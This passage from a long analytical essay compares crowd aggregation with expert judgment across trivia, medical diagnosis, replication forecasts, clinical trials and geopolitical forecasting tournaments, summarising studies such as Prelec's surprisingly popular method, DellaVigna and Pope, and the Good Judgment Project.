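Showing people the consensus lowered the crowd's rank, while showing them recent or confident answers made no significant difference. The first three people to answer a question saw none of this information, so chance determined whether the question started well or badly. After a bad start, the crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but those that saw the consensus did not. In terms of the formula for an average, showing the consensus turns the early respondents' errors into a bias that everyone shares.

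On numerical questions, however, the evidence of harm depends on the measure. The crowd that saw the consensus ranked worse than the crowd that saw nothing, but its average relative error was smaller (19% against 22%). A few questions with very large errors could explain this, since they affect an average error much more than an average rank. The evidence of harm is clearer for multiple-choice questions, because the share of right answers also fell.

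### When only a minority knows the answer

A majority vote fails when most people share a misconception, as in the reversed version of Condorcet's theorem. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy designed the "surprisingly popular" method for these cases in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their experiment agreed, probably because they knew that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who disagreed probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

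In this method, each person says whether the statement is true and predicts what percentage of other people will say that it is. The organiser averages the predictions and selects whichever answer received more votes than people predicted.

The Philadelphia question shows why this works. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, and only 60% say yes because some people know about Harrisburg. If people have a rough idea of both percentages but don't know which one is real, they will predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. If the average prediction is 75%, "yes" gets fewer votes than expected and "no" gets more (40% against 25%), so the method selects "no". In the experiment, people who thought that Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

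Giving more weight to people who were sure of their answers would not have produced the same result, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. Experiments on pairs of people point to a similar problem. According to the British Psychological Society, taking the more confident person's answer works only on questions that most people get right. On questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Bern has more inhabitants than Zurich, the less confident person is the better guide.

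Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses two questions that have the same votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The percentages below are from their idealised example, not their experiment.

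| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that the statement is true | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would vote yes if it were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if it were false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
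| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence look the same for both questions, but the predictions differ. A yes vote of 67% is lower than people predicted for Philadelphia and higher than they predicted for Columbia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

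These figures partly reflect the choice of questions. Every question about a state capital named the state's most populous city, which people often mistake for the capital. For the general knowledge test, the researchers chose 80 questions so that the majority in a pilot was wrong on 39 and right on 39, with votes evenly split on the other two. The method would have fewer errors to correct on questions that the majority mostly gets right.

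### Art prices and skin lesions

In the art test, 20 professionals (mostly gallery managers) and 20 graduate students who had never taken an art course estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. Fourteen of the professionals could distinguish cheap works from expensive ones to a statistically significant degree, compared with five of the students.

The professionals had more information than the laypeople, but both groups were biased towards low prices. The average professional had only a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, and a majority vote of the professionals was right about such a work only 10% of the time. Each professional sensibly started by assuming that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption 20 times. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by classing a work as expensive if about 25% of the group thought so, rather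 than 50%. This removed the bias in both groups, but each group's result still depended on how well its best members could tell the works apart.

For the medical test, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had established the correct answer for all 80 lesions, and each dermatologist saw 60 of them. After allowing for agreement by chance, the surprisingly popular answers agreed with the biopsies more closely than a majority vote or either of the methods based on confidence. With so few lesions and doctors, this is modest evidence that the surprisingly popular method helps with diagnosis.

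At least one attempt to reproduce the general result failed. In *When are Experts Wiser than the Crowd?* (van der Meeren, 2017), a thesis at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, a 2013 version of the approach did no better than the ordinary group answer on state capitals, and worse on a harder question about the number of beans in a jar. The thesis deserves little weight against the published experiments because it tested an earlier version and because small tests often miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, an experiment with 30 people and 50 questions showed a statistically significant benefit only about 40% of the time, even though every simulated person reasoned perfectly.

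The method can bring out knowledge that a minority has, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, but it cannot create knowledge that nobody has. The bean jar illustrates this limit, because nobody knows how many beans are in a jar just by looking at it.

### Does professional status predict accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation identifies the best-informed people. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, frog biology and weed ecology. The participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do. They next answered five to ten numerical questions about their own field, which the organisers had drawn from unpublished experimental results, regulatory databases and similar sources. After discussing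 their answers as a group, they privately answered again.

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even though some groups were mostly strangers. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated them with the size of participants' errors, so a negative correlation means that high-status participants did better. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

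This isn't strong evidence that status is unrelated to accuracy. In a group of 20, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, and the correlation in one workshop fell just short of that. Four of the six correlations were negative before the discussion and five were negative after it. Their average, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18 in both rounds. If that is the true value, status predicts accuracy but explains only about 3% of the differences between people.

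*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reported a similar result from a later exercise on the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, employer and age were not clearly related to accuracy among the 76 participants. The paper found some evidence that people who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated.

Burgman and colleagues also found that each group's average estimate was about as good as, or better than, that of its most highly regarded member, with one narrow exception. But they compared the group's average after discussion with that member's answers before it. Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, so the comparison favored the averages for a reason unrelated to averaging.

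All the participants had at least some relevant training, so these results concern differences among specialists. They are not evidence that a random member of the public could estimate the spread of a weed as well as an ecologist can. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do. They advise testing specialists to find the most accurate ones.

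### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medical diagnosis is useful for comparing groups with individual experts because doctors judge many similar cases, and a biopsy or later examination often shows who was right. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms and reported that the groups outperformed the best radiologist. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) examined when groups outperform their best member.

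The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. Because each doctor had judged many cases, the researchers could calculate each one's accuracy and combine the doctors' answers in simulated groups. The two rules for combining answers were to take a majority vote or to use the answer of the most confident doctor. With either rule, a group could outperform its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate, and it did worse than that doctor if their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for different levels of accuracy in the best doctor.

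An invented example shows why. Suppose that three doctors err independently and decide by majority vote.

| Accuracy of the three doctors | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 80%, 75% | 80% | 90% |
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 73% | 83% |

In both groups, the vote is more accurate than the average doctor. In the first group, it is also more accurate than the best doctor (90% against 85%). In the second, the two weaker doctors can outvote the strongest one when she is right, so the patient would be better off seeing only her.

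*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same condition for X-rays of the lower spine. It also concludes that a hospital should pool diagnoses if it doesn't know how accurate its doctors are, since a group usually beats a doctor picked at random. If the hospital has records of their accuracy, it can do better by grouping doctors of similar accuracy or relying on the best one.

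Without such records, the doctors' own answers may help identify who is more accurate. In separate work, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues used a mathematical argument and simulations to show that people whose yes/no decisions resemble those of others tend to be more accurate. This makes sense when the majority is usually right. On the Philadelphia question, where the majority was wrong, the same rule would favour people who didn't know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

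Pooling can also make up for a lack of specialised training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found that groups of non-specialists outperformed single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field (*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*). In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, groups of eight non-experts matched the average expert. Both findings compare a group with one expert, not with a group of experts. Barnett and colleagues' non-specialists were medically trained, so their success doesn't show that a lay crowd could replace a specialist.

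Pooling diagnoses can improve accuracy considerably on hard cases. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a way to combine doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses, for example by giving one point to a doctor's first choice, half a point to the second, and so on. On 1,333 cases, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and pooled groups of ten were right 76% of the time, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*.

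### Known facts and future events

In nearly all these tests, the answer already existed when people gave their estimates, and often someone in the group could have known it. With a question about next year, there may be nobody who knows the answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewording such questions to ask what is more likely "given current evidence". The goal of their method would then be to find the answer that the evidence best supports, which may still turn out to be wrong.

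Test designers also tend to choose questions on which knowledge makes a difference. Simoiu and colleagues tried to avoid questions that left no room for expertise, and some forecasting questions are of that kind. Five of their 50 topics concerned future events, such as the Academy Awards and a college basketball tournament, but none of the five required much technical knowledge.

Percentage errors can't show whether the future is harder to estimate than known facts, because the quantities being estimated are so different. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports that pooled economic forecasts missed by about 20% on average, compared with 1% or less for the weight of Galton's ox. But the ox was an unusually easy target. The crowds in Simoiu and colleagues' experiment missed known facts by 22% when they saw no one else's answers.

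More importantly, forecasts differ from factual questions in that one surprise can make many of them wrong at once. Someone's error about the population of Chad has little to do with their error about the calories in a sandwich, so 20 factual questions are close to 20 separate tests. But an unexpected recession makes almost everyone's forecasts of growth, employment and tax revenue too high. We may therefore learn little more about a forecaster's skill from 20 economic forecasts for the same year than from two or three.

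## Predicting the results of scientific studies

Researchers can also ask specialists and other people to predict the result of the same unpublished study, so nobody can recall the answer. The forecasters usually learn who was right within months or a few years. Many of these questions are more technical than the trivia and price estimates used in most laboratory tests.

### Fifteen ways to motivate a worker

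DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers on Mechanical Turk to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers earned one point for each pair of presses. They were randomly assigned to 18 treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions. Some treatments offered money for every 100 points. Others used a donation to the Red Cross, a payment several weeks later, a comparison with other workers, or only a request to try hard.

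Forecasters saw the average score in three treatments (1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with one cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents) and predicted the average in the other 15. The experts were 208 academics, mostly behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists. PhD students in economics, undergraduates who had taken at least one economics course, MBA students and Mechanical Turk workers predicted the same 15 averages. In the table, errors are in points, and a rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the treatments in the right order.

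| Forecasters | Error, one person | Error, average of five | Error, average of whole group | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, average of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 114 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 171 | 118 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 115 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 129 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
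| 762 online workers | 272 | 173 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The experts' average forecast was off by about 5% of the average score and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging five experts' forecasts gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement over a single expert, as the theory of small groups would suggest, and averaging 20 gave almost all of it. About 37% of experts beat the average forecast for any one treatment, but they were rarely the same people from one treatment to the next.

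Averaging did not remove the errors that the experts shared. One treatment offered a 1% chance of winning a dollar for every 100 points, and another offered a 50% chance of two cents, so both paid an average of one cent per 100 points. The experts expected the 1% chance to produce slightly more effort (1,967 points against 1,941), perhaps because behavioural economists often find that people give too much weight to small chances. It produced less (1,896 against 1,977).

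A typical expert was much more accurate than a typical online worker. But the average of all 762 workers' predictions was more accurate than a typical expert (an error of 147 against 169). The average of five experts' predictions was clearly more accurate than the workers' average. A typical undergraduate was less accurate than a typical expert, but the undergraduates' average was slightly more accurate than the experts' average.

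The online workers did badly mainly because they underestimated effort in general. A quarter of them predicted an overall average at least 200 points too low, and almost no experts were that far off. Averaging the workers' predictions removed 82% of their squared error, but the remaining error was still nearly twice the experts' because so many workers had guessed too low.

Individual online workers ranked the treatments as well as individual experts did, and the workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual results. But DellaVigna and Pope had planned to measure errors in points and added rank correlation after colleagues suggested it. With only 15 treatments, the workers' average forecast could also have ranked them better than the experts' average by chance.

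### Credentials and test questions

Academic credentials did not help identify the more accurate experts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited third of the experts did best. Having written a paper on a treatment's subject did not improve forecasts of that treatment, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error. An expert's field and experience using Mechanical Turk for research also made little difference. The experts had predicted that highly cited academics would do better than others and that PhD students would do worse.

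A test question was more useful for identifying good forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope used how well each person predicted the effect of a simple payment of four cents per 100 points, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising 20% of the undergraduates and PhD students. On the other treatments, these students' errors were 15% lower than the experts'. The top 20% of online workers, picked in the same way, roughly matched the experts. DellaVigna and Pope call the people they picked "superforecasters", although these people had no record in forecasting tournaments.

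The subject was not very technical. Anyone can imagine being paid to press keys, and the three known results showed roughly how much money matters. The study is good evidence that economists have little advantage in predicting how people respond to simple incentives, but much weaker evidence about subjects that laypeople have never encountered.

### Forecasting social trends

Unexpected events can change a social trend, whereas an experiment holds almost everything constant except the treatment. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on a project led by Igor Grossmann that tested social scientists' forecasts of such trends early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first tournament, 86 teams made monthly forecasts of up to 12 measures for the United States from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures covered life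 satisfaction, emotions on Twitter, support for the two main parties, political polarization, and attitudes about race and gender. Each team received 39 months of earlier data, as did 802 members of the American public who made forecasts through an online survey site.

Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the laypeople. They did significantly better on four measures: life satisfaction, polarization, and two measures of how strongly people associate careers with men. A second statistical analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. On the other eight measures, the evidence favoured no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

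This result is often hard to interpret because the paper describes the public's forecasts as those of a crowd, but its main test compares the errors of individual laypeople with those of individual teams. That test doesn't show how an averaged lay crowd would do against averaged scientists. Comparing trend lines through each group's forecasts comes closer. The two lines overlapped for six measures, the scientists' line was closer to the truth for five, and the public's was closer for one. The scientists had a modest advantage on this rougher test, although the researchers warn that comparing the lines by eye can mislead.

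Simple statistical models were hard to beat. The project compared the scientists' forecasts with the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three on only one measure. In a second tournament, which began in November 2020 with 120 teams and six more months of data, they were better than all three on five measures, but their errors on polarization were about twice those of the straight-line trend. Beating all three is a demanding standard, since nobody knew in advance which would do best.

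The pandemic made many forecasts wrong at once. Teams tended to start from the last few months of data, just as several measures were shifting sharply. Their errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six, when some measures returned towards their earlier levels. This is the opposite of the normal pattern, in which forecasters do worse the further ahead they look.

Teams whose members had published on a topic forecast it more accurately, unlike the economists in the key-pressing study, but this expertise explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Teams with experience of forecasting tournaments and teams that used simpler models also did better. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy. In the first tournament, scientists' forecasts that used past data were better than the public's, but the roughly 42% that relied only on intuition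 or theory were not.

### Which psychology findings replicate?

When researchers replicate an experiment by repeating it with new participants, they often fail to get the original result. Forecasting whether a replication will succeed requires judging how plausible the claim is and how strong the original evidence was. Laypeople can judge plausibility without training, but judging the evidence usually takes some knowledge of statistics.

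Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Fourteen had replicated and 13 had not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. One group read a short plain-language summary of each study and was right 59% of the time. A second group was also told how strong the original evidence was, with a description such as "moderate evidence", and was right 67% of the time.

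These percentages refer to individual answers, and the crowd was more accurate when its members agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a synopsis by the same researchers, combines the answers of both groups. Participants largely agreed that ten of the findings would replicate, and nine did. They largely agreed that four would fail to replicate, and none of them replicated. Opinion was divided on the other 13, of which five replicated.

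Researchers have made similar forecasts in surveys and in prediction markets. In four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, the markets were right about 73% of the time and the surveys about 66%. Hoogeveen and colleagues took their 27 findings from two of these projects. Researchers' survey forecasts were right 86% of the time in the first project and 67% in the second. *Predicting replication outcomes* (Forsell, Viganola and colleagues, 2019) reports that the market in the second project was right 75% of the time.

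Expertise explains at most part of the gap of 8 to 27 percentage points between these figures and the laypeople's 59%. Some of the gap comes from averaging, because the researchers' figures are for combined forecasts and the laypeople's are for individual answers. The researchers also had more than a plain-language summary to work with.

Their forecasts are also far from perfect. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of whether 28 classic psychology experiments would replicate. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes and average survey answers 0.26, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the earlier projects. The market implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and the survey 65%, but only 57% did.

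### What happens without the plain-language summary

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, instead showed 405 laypeople on Mechanical Turk the original text of the abstracts and methods from 89 psychology papers, without the results sections. Each paper received about 50 forecasts.

The workers took the task seriously, correctly stating how many people had taken part in the experiment in 92% of responses. But their average forecast was above 50% for every paper, from 58% for the least convincing to 81% for the most. Only 36 of the 89 findings had replicated, so the crowd was right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who always predicted failure.

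The crowd was not merely too optimistic. Its higher forecasts did not go to the findings that replicated, so lowering them all by the same amount would not have made it a useful guide. One reason is that workers trusted papers they could understand:

| How well the worker understood the abstract | Average forecast of success | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 61% | 52% |
| Could make a rough guess | 65% | 44% |
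| General idea | 70% | 41% |
| Very clear | 74% | 32% |

This is the shared bias that the theory predicts for lay crowds on technical questions. Only 13% of the individual forecasts were below 50%.

The missing summaries may be only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that their papers came from a project with a lower replication rate, and that researchers also found its results harder to predict. Researchers' survey forecasts for that project were right only 58% of the time. More than half of Hoogeveen and colleagues' participants were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam, who may be better at reading psychology than the average online worker. An experiment that randomly gave people either the summary or the original text would separate the effect of the summaries from these other differences.

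Experience in judging research may matter less than one would expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 88 beginners with 98 people who had more training in evaluating social science. Working in groups, participants predicted whether claims from early pandemic research would replicate, then discussed each claim and revised their forecasts. On the 29 claims with usable replications, the beginners were right about 69% of the time and the experienced participants about 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right about 66% of the time. Neither group specialised in all the papers' subjects, so the study tests general research skill rather than domain expertise.

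### Cancer experiments in the laboratory

Preclinical research tests possible treatments in cells and animals before anyone tries them on patients. Judging it requires knowledge that few people outside biology have. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers to predict the results of attempts to repeat six mouse experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original.

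Five of the six repeats had results by the time of the paper, and all five failed on both counts. The experts' mean Brier score for statistical significance was 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, four in five of their forecasts of significance were on the wrong side of 50%, so averaging them could not have corrected the error.

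Experts scored worse on the studies closest to their own research (0.61) than on the others (0.52; lower is better), though this gap may be due to chance. More widely cited researchers did somewhat better. Fifty-eight trainees in molecular biology also judged three of the experiments. When predicting significance for those three, the experts had a better mean score than the trainees (0.43 against 0.51), but both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time.

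All five replications failed, so pessimists automatically scored well and nobody could show an ability to tell good studies from bad ones. Five results are also too few to show how optimistic the field is in general. Later evidence from the completed project suggests that the optimism was at least partly mistaken. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) concluded that preclinical research seems to recommend many irreproducible findings for further development.

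### Clinical trials

In a clinical trial, researchers choose a primary outcome in advance, such as whether patients live longer, and the trial is "positive" if the new treatment does significantly better on it. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists to forecast five trials each in their own specialty. On average, the oncologists gave a trial a 34% chance of being positive, close to the actual rate of 40%.

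The oncologists could not tell which trials would succeed. If one successful and one unsuccessful trial are picked at random from those they forecast, guessing would have given the successful trial the higher chance 50% of the time. Individual oncologists did so 52% of the time, and their combined forecasts did so 43% of the time. Averaging improved the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.29 to 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. A simple algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19.

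Experts did better in a later study. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. The practice made no significant difference. Both groups scored about 0.21 to 0.22, which is better than always saying 50%. When a positive trial was paired with a negative one, they gave the positive trial the higher chance 70% to 73% of the time. Both studies covered few trials, so chance may explain some of the disagreement between them.

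*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) asked people who lead clinical trials to forecast the outcomes of their own trials soon after registering them. These people should know more about their trials than anyone else.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Brier score using past rates |
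|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recruiting enough patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishing on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three outcomes. On average, they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. The squared gap between those figures, (0.72 − 0.13)² = 0.35, is about two-thirds of the Brier score for that question. Knowing how often other trials finish late would have helped them far more than knowing the details of their own.

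For primary outcomes, however, the investigators could distinguish between trials. When comparing a positive trial with one that wasn't, they had given the positive trial the higher chance about 76% of the time, although their Brier score was no better than always guessing 50%. This is what we would expect if subject knowledge improves discrimination but not calibration. Their forecasts might be useful if corrected for optimism. Averaging could not correct them here, because each investigator forecast only their own trial.

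### Does the experts' advantage grow in medicine?

None of the biomedical studies asked laypeople or superforecasters to make the same forecasts, so they can't show whether a lay crowd would have matched the oncologists' poor scores or done worse. The closest comparison group is the molecular biology trainees, who know far more about cancer experiments than the public does.

The experts did worse against simple baselines in medicine than in the key-pressing experiment, but the choice of questions may explain this. Doctors are supposed to run a randomized trial only when it is uncertain which treatment is better, and many would consider a trial unethical or a waste of money if specialists could confidently predict its result. The sample therefore probably leaves out the questions on which medical knowledge helps most.

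How skilled forecasters appear depends partly on how many findings replicate. Most groups that forecast replications expected too many successes, which reduces accuracy slightly when two-thirds of the findings replicate and greatly when none do. A group could therefore appear less skilled in cancer biology than in psychology even if it made forecasts the same way in both.

Organisers also gave forecasters different amounts of help. The online workers who ranked incentives so well had three results to start from, and the laypeople who judged 27 psychology findings had summaries written by experts. Specialists had therefore already done some of the technical work for both groups. When Wang and colleagues had laypeople read the papers themselves, the crowd's forecasts contained almost no useful information. This is the best evidence here that lay crowds fall behind as material becomes more technical,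 but it comes from psychology, and the researchers who forecast results from the same project were right only 58% of the time.

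## Forecasting tournaments on world events and epidemics

Generalist forecasters became known for forecasting elections, wars and treaties. Anyone who follows the news can form a view on these subjects, although some people spend decades studying a single region. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that such specialists forecast events in their own area no better than "dilettantes". Many readers concluded that well-informed amateurs can match experts.

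Leech also remembered the dilettantes in Tetlock's book as laypeople, until he checked. In the discussion under his 2022 review with Yagudin, he explains that they were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their own specialism. Tetlock defines "dilettante" only in his last appendix. The undergraduates in the book, who come closest to a lay group, did far worse than the experts.

These results suggest that general knowledge of politics helps a great deal and that deeper knowledge of one region adds little. But they compare two kinds of experts, so they can't show whether a crowd would beat either. Yagudin adds that nobody had yet identified skilled amateurs for Tetlock to test.

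### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

IARPA's tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, identified skilled amateurs. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius published leaked early results, and the claim spread that the best forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That paper can't have been the column's source, because it covers questions from August 2013 to May 2014.

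Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with an internal prediction market where US intelligence analysts traded with points instead of money. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), this market was one of two crowd forecasting systems that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2010 and 2020. The other came out of IARPA's tournament.

On 139 questions, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's most accurate aggregate scored 0.15, about 35% lower. The result depended heavily on how the project combined its forecasts, as Leech and Yagudin point out:

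| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted and extremised aggregate | Clearly better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The winning aggregate used only recent forecasts from selected participants. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues picked this method from about twenty after seeing the scores, which tends to make the winner look better than it is, although they replied that several other methods scored within 2% of it.

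Both sides' forecasts were therefore aggregates, but the project used a much more elaborate method. Yagudin thinks the same method might have improved the analysts' forecasts considerably, but nobody has published a test of this. Commenters on the review suggested other reasons for the gap, including the gift cards the project's forecasters received and a tendency among analysts to give secret information too much weight. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialisms, so even if they had lost a fair comparison, it would not have shown that generalists forecast better than domain experts.

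The winning aggregate also included regular forecasters. Leech and Yagudin originally wrote that it consisted only of superforecasters, as members of the Good Judgment Project had in a 2017 paper. A reader objected that it drew on thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. Yagudin wrote that he knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, an academic paper published two years after the correction, still wrongly cites Goldstein and colleagues as showing that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

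Replying to the review for Good Judgment, Warren Hatch said it was hard to draw conclusions about superforecasters from studies that mostly didn't include any, and that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. His first point is fair, but it also removes much of the evidence for the popular claim.

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They were much less sure whether good forecasters beat experts, because few studies had made the comparison and most of those were weak. In several, the experts had goals other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good aggregate forecast. Leech and Yagudin also gave a 40% probability that expertise could bring large gains in more complex fields such as machine learning, where recruiting competent professionals who enjoy forecasting might work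 better.

### Do analysts forecast better in a market or in a report?

Intelligence analysts normally give their forecasts in written reports, using phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of percentages. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested how accurate those reports were. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the agreed view of several leading specialists from different agencies, and posted matching questions on the analysts' internal prediction market, which several hundred analysts used regularly.

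Five other experienced analysts turned the reports' wording into numbers by writing down the probability that each report implied. These probabilities were off by 0.416 on average, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. Market prices on the same days were off by 0.302.

The market's users could have had newer information, since the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But if that explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, and it was largest for the questions posted soonest (0.170) and nearly zero for those posted after more than 50 days (0.017). The market also stayed ahead when the readers adjusted their interpretations for events since publication.

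A bigger problem is whether the readers understood the reports as their authors meant them. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the readers had largely written down their own opinions. They had given their personal forecasts just before reading, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with their interpretations. He also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had left out:

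| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Interpretation adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before they opened the reports, individual readers did about as well as the market. They did slightly better afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mandel concluded that the study could not show whether the market was better than traditional analysis.

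His objection is strong but not decisive. A reader's opinion and a report should agree to some extent even if the reader interprets the report perfectly, because both are forecasts of the same events. The tie between the readers and the market also depends on the measure, since the readers' first forecasts had a larger absolute error than the market's (0.371 against 0.302).

None of these scores is impressive. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, well below the market's. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the probabilities from both the market and the reports were clearly too high overall. Events that the market gave around a 70% chance happened only 27% of the time.

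The reports were still useful. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts away from a report's apparent conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those changes improved accuracy. The specialists' explanations apparently contained knowledge that the specialists did not use well in their own forecasts, at least as readers understood those forecasts.

### Small elite crowds against larger ones

The Good Judgment Project's last season gives a cleaner test of whether selecting forecasters improves accuracy. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's elite "superforecasters" with more than three times as many ordinary participants on the same 136 questions. In each group, some people traded in a prediction market, while others gave probabilities in a poll, working in teams that could share information. All the scores are for aggregate forecasts, on the version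 of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2.

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
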